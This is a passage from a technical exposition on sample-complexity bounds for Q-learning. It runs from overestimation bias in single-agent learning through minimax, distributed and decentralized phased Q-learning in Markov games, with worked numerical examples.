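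The size of b depends on the learning rate. A single target varies because the process either stays or leaves, and its variance is γ²p(1 − p)V*², or about 0.19/(1 − γ). A small constant rate η reduces this variance by a factor of η/2. The averaged noise is then close to normal, and the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds their mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Together these give

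B ≈ 0.13 · √( η/(1 − γ)³ ).

A lower learning rate would shrink the overestimate, but it would also make the error in state 3 shrink more slowly. State 3 has no noise, and after n updates its error is exactly (1 − η(1 − γ))^n/(1 − γ). Unless η is at least about 1/((1 − γ)n), most of the initial error remains. With that value of η, B is about 0.13/√((1 − γ)⁴n), which is where the fourth power comes from.

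A table that starts at zero initially underestimates state 1, and this could cancel the overestimate there. State 3 also prevents this cancellation from making the error small in every state. The part of the initial error that remains in state 1 is never larger than the error x that remains in state 3, so the error is x in state 3 and at least B − x in state 1. The larger of these is at least B/2.

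The full proof divides constant learning rates into three ranges. At very low rates, the estimate for state 2 stays too close to zero. At rates above about 1/((1 − γ)²n), the same estimate fluctuates too much. The proof needs state 1 only for the range in between, where Q-learning works best.

### Why one action per state removes a factor

State 2 differs from state 1 only in lacking the second action. Its noise also feeds back through the discounted update, but the noise is positive about as often as negative, so contributions from different periods largely cancel. The standard deviation of its estimate settles at about 0.27·√η/(1 − γ). At η = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.9, this is 0.025, compared with an overestimate of 0.04 in state 1. At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the overestimate is 1.3.

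With η again near 1/((1 − γ)n), the error in state 2 is of order 1/√((1 − γ)³n), so the number of samples needed for a given error grows as the third power of the effective horizon. Li, Cai and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for every problem with one action per state, where Q-learning reduces to temporal difference learning. The same reasoning applies to players who only evaluate a fixed set of policies, because their targets contain no maximum.

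The maximum also makes the errors lopsided. Chen, Chi and colleagues compare Q-learning with a second table that receives the same samples but always uses the optimal policy's action instead of the maximum. This second table never exceeds the first, and its error is at most about 1/√((1 − γ)³n), so Q-learning can underestimate by no more than that. Its overestimates can reach 1/√((1 − γ)⁴n). Double Q-learning is designed to remove this bias by keeping two tables, one to select the action and the other to supply its value. In 2021 Li, Cai and colleagues still considered it unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs less data.

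### The limit for every algorithm

Mohammad Azar and colleagues proved in 2013 that, even with a simulator, every algorithm needs about N/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples in the worst case, where N is the number of state-action pairs. State 2 shows where the third power comes from. Its value is 1/(1 − γp), so a small error in p changes the value by about 0.56/(1 − γ)² times that error. After n observed transitions, the standard error of p is about √((1 − γ)/(3n)). The resulting error in the value is

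0.32 / √( (1 − γ)³n ),

and no method can know the value more accurately than it knows p.

For γ = 0.99, counting how often the process stays in state 2 gives a standard error of 0.13 after about 6 million transitions. Plain Q-learning needs η = 10⁻⁶ to bring the overestimate in state 1 down to 0.13. At that learning rate, it takes about 700 million updates to reduce the initial error in state 3 from 100 to 0.1. Model-based methods, which estimate all the transition probabilities and then solve the estimated problem, match the general limit at every accuracy, but they must store those probabilities.

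The third power is a worst case. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, replace one factor of the effective horizon with the span H, the difference between the largest and smallest values of V*. Their leading term is H/((1 − γ)²ε²), and they prove a matching lower bound. In the four-state problem H is 1/(1 − γ), which restores the third power. They also show that if the process mixes within t_mix steps under every policy, about t_mix³/ε² samples are enough to learn Q* up to a common additive constant, regardless of the horizon. Learning a good policy still generally requires the factor 1/(1 − γ)², because small losses from wrong actions add up over time.

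### Variance reduction

Variance-reduced Q-learning reaches the third power without estimating a full model. Wainwright analysed it for a simulator in 2019, and Li, Wei and colleagues adapted it to a single trajectory. The learner works in epochs. At the start of each epoch it freezes a copy of its table, Q̄. It then collects a batch of transitions and, for each pair, averages the targets computed from Q̄. In the updates that follow, the target for a visited pair is

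(target from the current table) − (target from Q̄) + (batch average for the pair).

Both single-transition targets use the same next state, so most of their noise cancels. If the current table and Q̄ differ by at most D, the two targets differ by at most γD. The learner can therefore use a learning rate η of about (1 − γ)², up to a logarithmic factor and a cap of 1/t_mix, however small ε is. The remaining noise in an entry is about D·√η, and feedback multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the resulting noise is a fraction of D. Each epoch reduces the error by a constant factor until the noise in the batch averages dominates, so the number of epochs is logarithmic in 1/((1 − γ)²ε).

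Plain Q-learning uses one learning rate both to average out noise and to reduce the influence of its initial table. For that influence to fade quickly enough, the algorithm can average over only about a fraction 1 − γ of its data. Variance reduction separates the two tasks. The batch average uses all the samples in the batch to reduce noise, and the less noisy updates reduce the influence of the initial table. Taking a maximum still creates some overestimation, but the noise that causes it is smaller.

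On one trajectory, the resulting bound is

1/( μ_min(1 − γ)³ · min{1, ε²} ) + t_mix/( μ_min(1 − γ) ),

up to logarithms. The first term has the optimal power of the horizon for ε ≤ 1, and it outweighs the second when ε ≤ 1/((1 − γ)√t_mix). Both conditions must hold for the whole bound to match the general limit. For γ = 0.9 and t_mix = 100, they amount to ε ≤ 1, and at ε = 0.1 with μ_min = 0.01 the first term is 10⁷ instead of the 10⁸ of plain Q-learning. With t_mix = 10⁴ the learner has to aim for ε ≤ 0.1 before the burn-in stops dominating.

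When ε is above 1, the first term stays constant, even though a looser target should require less data. As of November 2026, Chen, Chi and colleagues know of no model-free method that is optimal when ε is much larger than 1.

### Why these limits hold for games

A decision problem is a Markov game in which every other player has only one action, so any bound that holds for all Markov games must also hold for the four-state problem. Azar's limit applies to every algorithm that learns Q-functions in games. The fourth-power limit applies to algorithms that reduce to plain Q-learning, with one of the learning rates above, when every other player has only one action.

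The four-state theorem does not apply to the Nash gap. Both actions in state 1 are equally good, so every policy is an equilibrium and the gap is zero however wrong the table is. The third power still applies to the Nash gap, because the rate of Wang and colleagues also holds for learning a policy, and with one active player the Nash gap is that player's loss. Bounds that include several players' action counts need other constructions.

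### Rare visits and burn-in

If the hard part of the problem is at the state-action pair that a single trajectory visits least, the required number of steps grows by a factor of 1/μ_min. Li, Cai and colleagues report a matching lower bound for plain Q-learning in the 2024 version of their paper, so the accuracy term 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) is tight up to logarithms. When visits are uniform, 1/μ_min equals N, and the linear dependence on N also matches Azar's lower bound for all algorithms. In an easier problem, the least visited pair might have a predictable outcome and need few visits.

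The burn-in t_mix/(μ_min(1 − γ)) is harder to assess. As the alternating two-state chain shows, a long mixing time is not always an obstacle. But an algorithm does have to visit every pair, because it cannot learn the reward of a pair it has never visited. From the worst starting point, a trajectory shorter than the cover time misses some pair with probability above 1/2. If that pair's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any estimate of its Q-value is off by at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. An algorithm that stops before the cover time therefore fails with probability above 1/4 at any accuracy finer than 1/2.

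On the slow chain that Li, Wei and colleagues construct, the cover time is as long as t_mix/μ_min up to a logarithmic factor, so this part of the burn-in can be unavoidable. The argument does not show that the remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. State 3 shows that plain Q-learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) updates of an entry even without noise. But a slow chain may visit the same pair many times in a row, so these updates need not take 1/(1 − γ) separate windows. The extra factor may therefore come from the window proof.

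In other problems, slow mixing increases the data needed at every level of accuracy. *Optimal and instance-dependent guarantees for Markovian linear stochastic approximation* (Mou, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) studies systems of d linear equations that a learner observes only through a Markov trajectory. After n steps, the standard method has a squared error of order t_mix·d/n, so it needs on the order of t_mix·d/ε² steps to reach error ε. For a version that averages its iterates, the paper proves upper and lower bounds that agree in the leading term. The coefficients in these equations are averages over the stationary distribution, and tabular Q-learning does not have to estimate such averages.

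### The logarithms

The factor log(1/δ) is necessary in the general limit because even the best test between two nearby values of p has a failure probability that falls no faster than exponentially in the number of samples. With N separate unknown probabilities, the factor becomes log(N/δ).

It is less clear that log(1/δ) must multiply the fourth power. The four-state theorem bounds a mean-square error and contains no δ. In the example with γ = 0.99 and η = 10⁻⁴, the overestimate of 1.3 is an average, so it does not grow as δ shrinks. Only the random fluctuation around that average depends on δ, and it has the smaller, third-power size. A logarithm of the number of actions does seem to multiply the fourth power. With 100 identical actions in state 1 instead of two, the expected maximum of the noise rises from 0.56 to 2.5 standard deviations, so keeping the same overestimate would take about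 20 times as much data.

With a constant learning rate, the logarithmic factor from the initial error is also unavoidable. State 3 reaches accuracy ε only if η(1 − γ)n is at least about log(1/((1 − γ)ε)), while the overestimate in state 1 limits η to about (1 − γ)³ε². Together, these conditions require n to be at least about log(1/((1 − γ)ε))/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). A learning rate that starts high and falls later might avoid the logarithmic factor.

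The higher powers of log n are probably artifacts of the proofs. With a simulator, the upper bound of Li, Cai and colleagues contains log⁴ n · log(N·n/δ), while their lower bound divides by log² n. The division comes from a conservative step that converts a mean-square fluctuation into an average absolute one. The normal approximation used above makes that conversion without losing a logarithm. For n = 10⁹, N = 100 and δ = 0.01, these logarithms separate the two bounds by a factor of about 2 × 10⁹, before counting the unspecified constants.

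## Players who observe every action

If a player's opponents never change their policies, they are in effect part of the environment, and the single-learner bounds apply. But the policy the player learns may do badly as soon as an opponent plays differently. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who sees every joint action can instead learn a policy that achieves the highest payoff that can be guaranteed against any opponent.

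### Minimax Q-learning

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to this aim. The table has an entry Q(s, a, b) for every state s, action a of player 1 and action b of player 2. Rewards are those of player 1, and player 2 receives their negatives. For a single state the entries form a matrix, with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. The value of a matrix M is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee by randomising well:

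val[M] = max over x of min over y of Σ x(a) · M(a, b) · y(b),

where x and y are probability distributions over the two players' actions and the sum runs over all joint actions. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of max and min does not matter. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, minimax Q-learning makes the update

new Q(s, a, b) = (1 − η) · old Q(s, a, b) + η · ( r + γ · val[ old Q(s′) ] ).

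Suppose the matrix for s′ has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2). If player 1 always picks the second row, the guaranteed payoff is 1. Playing the first row a quarter of the time yields 1.5 on average against either column, and no other mixture guarantees more, so the value is 1.5. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 2.35. Ordinary Q-learning on the joint table would use the largest entry, 3, and get a target of 3.7, but player 1 receives 3 only if the opponent cooperates.

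Finding the value of a larger matrix requires solving a small linear program at every update, which adds computing time but requires no extra data. The solution also gives the randomised strategy, which the player needs because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. Littman demonstrated the algorithm on a simple game whose optimal policy is probabilistic.

### Why errors still shrink by γ

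The maximum in ordinary Q-learning never changes by more than the largest change in the numbers it compares. The value of a matrix game has the same property. Let M and N be two matrices whose entries differ by at most D, and let x be player 1's best strategy in M. Against any y, the payoff is a weighted average of matrix entries, with weights that add up to one, so switching from M to N changes it by at most D. In N, the strategy x therefore still guarantees at least val[M] − D, and val[N] cannot be lower than that. Exchanging the roles of M and N gives

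| val[M] − val[N] | ≤ D.

The minimax version of the Bellman operator turns a table Q into

H(Q)(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ · E[ val[Q(s′)] ].

If two tables differ by at most D, their values at every next state also differ by at most D. The rest of the one-player argument applies unchanged, so H shrinks the difference to at most γD. H therefore has a single fixed point, Q*, and brings every other table closer to it at the same rate as in a one-player problem.

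This argument depends on the players having opposed interests. Suppose instead that player 1 chooses between two actions. The first gives player 1 a payoff of δ and player 2 a payoff of 10, and the second gives both players 0. Changing δ from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers player 2's equilibrium payoff from 10 to 0. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash Q-learning uses equilibrium payoffs of this kind in general games, so the same contraction argument does not apply, and they stressed that its convergence conditions are restrictive.

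### From one learner to a joint table

Suppose both players collect data with fixed behaviour policies. The states and joint actions then form one induced chain, and the error of an entry develops as it does for a single learner. The noise, now val[Q*(s′)] minus its average over next states, still has mean zero given the past. The error inherited from s′ is at most the largest error in the table, by the inequality for matrix games. The window argument for a single learner uses only these two facts and the visit counts, so the 2020 bound of Li, Wei and colleagues carries over:

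1/( μ_min(1 − γ)⁵ε² ) + t_mix/( μ_min(1 − γ) ),

up to constants and logarithms, with t_mix and μ_min now taken from the chain of states and joint actions.

The fourth power in the 2021 theorem follows less directly. The proof tracks the error through many steps, and in a game both the maximising and minimising actions at those steps change with the table.

More general theories also rest on the contraction. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) proves that such algorithms converge when a simpler synchronous version does, and applies the result to Q-learning, including Q-learning for Markov games. *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning…* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) treats learning from a trajectory as solving a fixed-point equation with Markovian noise, and bounds the mean-square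 error after finitely many steps. Minimax Q-learning solves an equation of the same type.

The number of entries in a joint table is the number of states times the product of the players' action counts, and 1/μ_min is at least that large. With ten states and two players who have five actions each, the joint table has 250 entries, while a table indexed only by the state and the player's own action has 50. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and equally frequent visits to all entries, the accuracy term of the bound is 2.5 × 10⁹ for the joint table and 5 × 10⁸ for the smaller one. Each additional player with five actions multiplies the joint table's size by five.

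Unequal exploration makes this worse, because the probabilities of rare actions multiply. If the game is in a given state a tenth of the time and each of two players chooses a particular action there 5 per cent of the time, the two actions coincide in that state once every 4,000 steps on average.

In the earlier game where two players push or wait, player 1 pushes half the time. If player 2 pushes one time in ten, the rarest combination of state and joint action has probability 0.025. If player 2 pushes one time in a hundred, that probability drops to 0.0025. Player 1's own state-action pairs have probability 0.25 in both cases. The accuracy term for the joint table is therefore ten times that for player 1's own table in the first case and a hundred times in the second. With the joint table, player 1 has to wait for the opponent's rare actions but gets a policy that is safe against every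 opponent. The smaller table only yields a best response to this one.

Adding the joint action to the chain lengthens the mixing time by at most one step. The players choose their actions based on the state, using fixed policies, so once the state is close to its stationary distribution, the joint actions are too. In the push-or-wait game, the joint chain mixes exactly as fast as the chain of player 1's own pairs.

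A learner that must estimate every entry of the Q-table needs a number of samples that grows with the product of the players' action counts, because each entry may have its own reward. Finding an equilibrium does not always require the whole table, and some methods that learn from a simulator or restarted episodes avoid this growth.

### A finite-time analysis with independent samples

*Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023) bounds the error of minimax Q-learning after a given number of updates. The main analysis covers a game with alternating moves, in which player 2 sees player 1's action before replying. Neither player therefore needs to randomise, and the value of a matrix is the largest of its row minima. In the example with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), the value is 1, compared with 1.5 under simultaneous moves, so player 2 gains 0.5 by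 moving second. According to Lee, the analysis extends to simultaneous moves with minor adjustments.

The samples are independent. For each update, the learner draws a new state from a fixed distribution, both players draw actions from fixed behaviour policies, and the environment supplies the next state. The learning rate η is a constant between 0 and 1. Lee chose independent sampling for clarity and expects known techniques to extend the proof to samples from a trajectory. The theorem as stated contains no mixing time.

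Lee's proof treats the table as a switching system, a linear system whose matrix changes as it runs. Let x_k be the list of all table errors after k updates. It develops as

x_(k+1) = A_k · x_k + b_k + η · w_k.

The matrix A_k depends on which actions the current table favours and switches whenever those actions change. The term b_k arises because the favoured actions may not be optimal ones, and w_k is noise. Whichever actions the table favours, multiplying by A_k reduces the largest error at least by the factor

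ρ = 1 − η · μ_min · (1 − γ).

To deal with b_k, Lee constructs two comparison systems that omit this term but receive the same noise as the original. One stays above the true errors and the other stays below. For ordinary Q-learning, the lower system can follow the optimal policy, which makes it linear. In a game, fixing player 1's optimal action still leaves player 2 to minimise, and fixing player 2's optimal reply leaves player 1 to maximise, so both systems keep switching. Lee therefore compares each of them with a linear system in which both players follow their optimal policies. Subtracting the linear system from either comparison system cancels the noise, and the contraction bounds the remainder.

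Write n for the number of table entries and μ_max for the probability of the most frequent one. With rewards and initial entries between −1 and 1, the expected largest error after k updates is at most

27 · μ_max · n · √η / ( μ_min^(3/2) · (1 − γ)^(5/2) )

plus terms that vanish at the rate ρ^(k/2). (Lee states the theorem for the Euclidean length of the error, but the steps of the proof bound its largest entry.) As for a single learner, a constant learning rate brings the error down geometrically to a floor proportional to √η.

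Lee doesn't convert this into a sample count, but the conversion is short. Bringing the floor down to ε requires η to be of order μ_min³(1 − γ)⁵ε²/(μ_max²n²). The remaining terms then take about 1/(ημ_min(1 − γ)) updates to fade, which gives

μ_max² · n² / ( μ_min⁴ · (1 − γ)⁶ · ε² )

up to constants and logarithms. If all entries are equally likely, this is n⁴/((1 − γ)⁶ε²). For the 250-entry table it comes to 4 × 10¹⁷, compared with 2.5 × 10⁹ from the window argument. Since the window argument also works for independent samples, the difference comes from the proof and not from the game.

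### A multi-step variant

Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extend the target beyond the next state. With two steps, it is

r₁ + γ · val[Q(s₁)] + γθ · ( r₂ + γ · val[Q(s₂)] ),

where r₁, s₁ and r₂, s₂ are the rewards and states of the next two steps. The added part biases the target, so the weight θ has to fall to zero as learning proceeds. They prove that the table then converges to Q* with probability one, but give no rate.

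In experiments on games with ten states and five actions per player, 1,000 updates with the two-step target reduced the average error at γ = 0.7 from 1.48 to 0.30. At γ = 0.1, the ordinary target had a lower error, 0.04 compared with 0.08. On games with 240 table entries and γ = 0.8, the two-step version needed only 160 updates to match the error of ordinary minimax Q-learning after 1,000. However, each two-step update uses two transitions, and 160 updates cannot reach all 240 entries. The experiments therefore show faster early progress but give little evidence of how much data an accurate table requires.

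### From an accurate table to a near-equilibrium

Suppose every entry of the learned table Q is within ε of Q*. In each state, player 1 computes the best strategy x for the matrix Q(s) and plays it. Whatever strategy y player 2 uses, the payoff in the true matrix Q*(s) is at most ε below the payoff in Q(s), which is at least val[Q(s)]. That value is in turn at most ε below val[Q*(s)]. Together,

payoff of x against y in Q*(s) ≥ val[Q*(s)] − 2ε.

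Player 1 thus loses at most 2ε in the current step, provided that play from the next state on is optimal. But player 1 uses the learned table there too and may lose another 2ε, discounted by γ. The total loss relative to the value of the game is at most

2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

The same holds for player 2. If both players use their computed policies, player 1 can obtain at most 2ε/(1 − γ) more than the value of the game by switching alone, and player 2 can push player 1's payoff at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below it. The Nash gap is the distance between these two extremes, since the payoff that the players actually receive cancels when their possible gains are added. Hence

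Nash gap ≤ 4ε/(1 − γ).

The actual loss can be much smaller than this bound. If the learner estimates the rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) as (2.9, 0.1) and (1.1, 1.9), it plays the first row with probability 2/9 instead of 1/4. In the true matrix this guarantees 1.44 instead of 1.5, a loss of 0.06, while the bound is 0.2. But no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose player 1 alone chooses between rewards of 1 and 1 − 2ε in a game with a single state. Errors of ε in opposite directions make the two estimates equal, and a player who then always picks the worse action loses 2ε/(1 − γ).

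To guarantee a Nash gap of at most g, the learner needs ε = (1 − γ)g/4. This multiplies the accuracy term by 16/(1 − γ)² compared with learning the table to accuracy g, so the bound that carries over from the single learner becomes

16/( μ_min(1 − γ)⁷g² ) + t_mix/( μ_min(1 − γ) ).

For γ = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the table has to be accurate to 0.0025, which takes 1,600 times as much data as an accuracy of 0.1. The mixing term changes only by logarithmic factors, so slow mixing matters even less than it does for the Q-function. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² comes from deriving the policy guarantee from the table's worst-case error. With one active player, some methods need no more data to learn a good policy than to learn an accurate table.

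### Cooperating agents on a network

Joint-action tables also appear in games where the players share a goal. Lim and Lee (2024), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Distributed Q-Learning*, study agents who try to maximise the average of their rewards. Every agent sees the state and the joint action but only its own reward, and can exchange tables only with its neighbours in a network. At each step, every agent replaces its table with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' tables. It then corrects the entry just visited, using its own reward and the highest table value over joint actions in the next state.

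The agents' tables disagree because their rewards differ. Each averaging step shrinks the disagreement by a factor σ, the second-largest singular value of the matrix of averaging weights. Suppose the agents form a ring, and each gives weight 1/2 to its own table and 1/4 to each neighbour's. With four agents, σ is 0.5 and 1/(1 − σ) is 2. With twenty agents, 1/(1 − σ) rises to 41 because information takes longer to travel around the ring. The joint table grows much faster than 1/(1 − σ), since twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions per state.

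Earlier finite-time results for such networks needed strong assumptions. One of them required μ_min to exceed γ²μ_max, which fails even at γ = 0.5 if there are two states and the agents spend 10 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. Lim and Lee need only a chain that mixes and visits every entry. Their theorem for a single trajectory leads to a sample complexity of

max{ t_mix · μ_max²/( μ_min⁴(1 − γ)⁶ε² ), μ_max · √n/( μ_min³(1 − γ)⁴(1 − σ)ε ) },

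up to constants and logarithms. Their corollary has a minimum in place of this maximum, but that must be a slip. The learning rate has to be small enough to satisfy two conditions at once, so the more demanding one determines the number of samples, and their proof for independent samples does arrive at a maximum. A minimum would also let the requirement grow only as 1/ε for small ε, which contradicts the 1/ε² lower bound for every algorithm.

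With two agents, five actions each and four states, the table has 100 entries. If visits are uniform, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and t_mix = 100, the first term of the bound is 10¹⁴. The second term, which covers the network, is 10¹⁰ if both agents average their tables with equal weights. The 2020 bound for a single learner with a table of the same size is 10⁹.

The first term shows part of the improvement over Lee's earlier analysis. For independent samples, this term has the same form without t_mix and is n² times smaller than the sample count derived from Lee's theorem. Lim and Lee use the same switching method as Lee but bound the noise entry by entry, whereas Lee bounds the Euclidean length of the whole list of errors.

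**Mixing multiplies the accuracy term.** In Lim and Lee's proof, the noise includes the difference between the entry actually visited and the average over the stationary distribution. On a slowly mixing chain, this difference does not have mean zero given the recent past. The proof therefore conditions on the history up to τ steps earlier, where τ is the mixing time up to a logarithm, and splits the trajectory into τ interleaved sequences whose terms are τ steps apart. Over T steps, the noise in each sequence adds up to about √(T/τ). Adding the worst cases of all τ sequences gives √(τT), compared with √T for noise that has mean zero at every step. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes τ times as much data.

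The multiplication comes from this proof, not from learning on a trajectory. With a single agent, the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, which has a bound where the mixing time appears only in the burn-in. Lim and Lee cite that bound and write that their result "leaves room for improvement".

A network does not seem to change this. Averaging between neighbours leaves the mean of all tables unchanged, so an entry of the mean table changes only when the agents visit it. The mean table updates like a single learner's table, plus an error no larger than the agents' disagreement. Lim and Lee's bound on that disagreement does not depend on the mixing time. Applying the window argument to the mean table should therefore keep the mixing time in the burn-in and add a separate communication term that grows as 1/ε.

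## Players who see only their own actions and update in phases

Often a player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and may not even know that other players exist. It can still run ordinary Q-learning on a table indexed by the state and its own action. But if the other players are learning too, the values it is trying to estimate keep changing. David Leslie and Edmund Collins showed in 2005 that independent Q-learners can keep oscillating even in a game with a single state.

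### Holding the policies still

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divided play into exploration phases so that each player's environment stays fixed within a phase. Each player starts a phase with a baseline policy, which picks one definite action in every state. The player follows this baseline with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise chooses an action uniformly at random. Nobody changes their baseline until the phase ends, so the theory for a single learner applies within each phase. At the end of the phase, all players compare their baselines with their Q-tables and possibly choose new ones.

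The players exchange no messages, but they need a common clock. They also need a rule for changing their baselines that makes them converge, and Arslan and Yüksel's rule does this in weakly acyclic games.

The definition of this class uses only joint policies in which every player's policy is deterministic. A strict best reply is a best response that earns the player more than its current policy from at least one state. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every deterministic joint policy, the players can reach an equilibrium by switching to strict best replies one player at a time. Other sequences of switches may cycle.

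Every team (a game in which all players receive the same reward) is weakly acyclic. Each strict best reply raises the common value in some state and lowers it in none, so no joint policy can recur. Since there are finitely many joint policies, a sequence of strict best replies must end at an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium where such a sequence could end.

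Players without a coordinator cannot easily take turns, and switching simultaneously can fail. Suppose two players earn a reward only when they pick the same one of two options. If they start with different options and both switch, they still differ, and they can repeat this forever. Adding inertia to the update rule prevents this. A player keeps its baseline if it is a best reply. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline with probability λ and picks one of its best replies at random with probability 1 − λ. With λ = 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of the two mismatched players switches, and then they match.

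Arslan and Yüksel proved that if the phases are long enough, play in any given late phase is at an equilibrium with probability as close to one as desired. If the phases also grow fast enough, play settles permanently on one equilibrium. They did not determine how long the phases must be, but suggested that bounds for a single learner could be used to do so.

### The finite-sample theorem

Gao and colleagues did this by applying the single-learner theorem of 2020 to every player in every phase. Let n be the number of players, S the number of states, and A the largest number of actions available to any player. Let L be the number of switches on the shortest route to an equilibrium from the worst starting policy. The gap ζ is the smallest nonzero difference between the true values of two actions in the same state, over all players and all deterministic policies of their opponents.

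If all players have the same discount factor and exploration rate, their theorem guarantees an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ in any given phase after the K-th, provided that each phase has a length T_k of at least

(c₀/μ_min) · [ 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) + t_mix/(1 − γ) ] · log( n·L·S·A·T_k/δ̃ ) · log( 1/((1 − γ)²ε) )

and that

K ≥ L · [ (1 − δ̃)²p̂ − δ̃² ] / ( δ̃ · [ δ̃ + (1 − δ̃)p̂ ]² ),

ρ = 1 − [ 1 − (ζ/8 − ε)(1 − γ)/Γ ]^(1/(n − 1)).

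Here δ̃ is the allowed probability that some player learns an inaccurate table during L consecutive phases, and p̂ is a lower bound on the chance that accurate tables lead the players to an equilibrium within L phases. Γ measures how much an exploring opponent can change a Bellman target. The mixing time and minimum occupancy are those of the worst player in that phase.

The bracketed expression in the phase length is the 2020 single-learner bound, with its accuracy and mixing terms. Using the 2021 fourth-power bound instead would remove one factor of the effective horizon from the accuracy term. A player may keep its Q-table from the previous phase, because a table with entries between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) has no larger a worst-case error than a table of zeros.

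In a single-learner problem the user chooses ε. Here the theorem sets it to ζ/16, at least when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### The game fixes the accuracy

The players need value estimates only accurate enough to show which actions are best replies. Suppose every entry of a player's table is within e of its true value against the opponents' baselines. Then the estimated value of a best action is at most 2e below the highest estimate, while that of any other action is at least ζ − 2e below it. Gao and colleagues let a player accept every action whose estimated value is within ζ/4 of the highest. If e is below ζ/8, all best actions fall within this margin and all others are more than 3ζ/4 below the highest, so the player identifies its best replies exactly.

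The estimation error ε and the exploration error share this allowance of ζ/8.

To bound the exploration error, call it D. At least one of the n − 1 opponents explores in a given step with probability

q = 1 − (1 − ρ)^(n − 1).

Replacing the baseline opponents by exploring ones changes a one-step target by at most qΓ. The next state's value also differs by up to D, which the discount shrinks to γD. Hence D ≤ qΓ + γD, or

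D ≤ qΓ/(1 − γ).

The theorem gives half of the allowance to each error. Setting D = ζ/16 and solving for ρ gives the prescribed exploration rate, which for small ρ is about

ρ ≈ ζ(1 − γ) / ( 16(n − 1)Γ ).

Γ can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), the whole range of possible values. In that case ρ shrinks with the square of the effective horizon.

The fraction one eighth is stricter than necessary. With a cut-off at ζ/2 instead of ζ/4, errors of up to ζ/4 would do no harm, and the condition of Arslan and Yüksel allows this. The change would double ε and approximately double ρ. But no choice of cut-off removes the dependence on ζ. If two actions differ in value by 0.001, the players must learn their tables to an accuracy well below 0.001, even though confusing the two actions would barely reduce a player's return. They need this accuracy because the theorem guarantees an exact equilibrium, which requires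 resolving every near-tie that could arise in the game.

The players also need to know several parameters in advance. The cut-off depends on ζ; the exploration rate depends on ζ, Γ and the number of players; and the learning rate depends on the mixing time. A player who is unaware of the others could not compute these values, so someone who knows the game would have to supply them.

### Players and phases in the logarithm

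The single-learner theorem's guarantee fails with probability δ₀. For all n players to succeed in L consecutive phases, nL of these guarantees must hold, and the chance that at least one fails is at most nLδ₀. Setting this bound equal to δ̃ turns log(S·A·T_k/δ₀) into log(n·L·S·A·T_k/δ̃). Doubling the number of players adds only 0.7 to this logarithm.

The proof needs only L successful phases in a row, not K, because a failure is not fatal. If a player misjudges its best replies and play leaves an equilibrium, it can return. Let x be the probability of being at an equilibrium at the start of a block of L phases. Play at an equilibrium stays there with probability at least 1 − δ̃. From anywhere else, it reaches one by the end of the block with probability at least (1 − δ̃)p̂. The probability at the end of the block is therefore at least

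(1 − δ̃) · [ x + p̂(1 − x) ].

Repeating this brings the lower bound towards

(1 − δ̃)p̂ / ( δ̃ + (1 − δ̃)p̂ ),

which is close to one only if δ̃ is much smaller than p̂. The failure probability per block must be roughly p̂ times the overall δ, so log(1/δ̃) contains log(1/p̂). This part of the logarithm can be larger than the contribution from the number of players.

### Why the number of phases explodes

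The formula for p̂ follows one particular route to equilibrium. At each of its L switches, the right player must abandon its baseline and pick the right replacement, while everyone else stays put. If all players have the same inertia λ and the same number of deterministic policies, M, then

p̂ = [ (1 − λ) · λ^(n − 1) / M ]^L.

A player with A actions in each of S states has M = A^S policies. With four players, two actions, five states, λ = 1/2 and L = 4, M is 32 and p̂ is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

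When δ̃ is small compared with p̂, K must be about L/(p̂δ̃). Since δ̃ has to be about p̂δ, K must be about L/(p̂²δ). The four-player example would need around 10²³ phases for δ = 0.1.

Part of this comes from a loose step in the proof. Gao and colleagues count only the smallest possible gain per block, which is proportional to δ̃. But the recursion above multiplies the distance to its limit by (1 − δ̃)(1 − p̂) in every block, so about (L/p̂) · log(1/δ̃) phases are enough. That reduces 10²³ to about 7 × 10¹², which is still impractical. The rest comes from p̂, which is calculated as if the player chose among all M policies, when it chooses only among its best replies. If every best reply in the example were unique, the chance of following the route would be 1/65,536.

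### Less exploration, slower mixing

Gao and colleagues use a reachability assumption to quantify how a low exploration rate slows mixing and lowers the minimum occupancy. It requires a number of steps H and a probability κ > 0 such that, for any two states, some sequence of H joint actions leads from the first to the second with probability at least κ. They also assume that the induced chain does not run in a fixed cycle.

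Every player picks any given action with probability at least ρ/A, even if its baseline never uses it. The n players therefore play any given joint action with probability at least (ρ/A)^n, and any given sequence of H joint actions with probability at least (ρ/A)^(nH). From any state, the chain thus reaches any other state in H steps with probability at least

β = κ · (ρ/A)^(nH).

The long-run share of time in each state is also at least β. Multiplying by the smallest action probability gives

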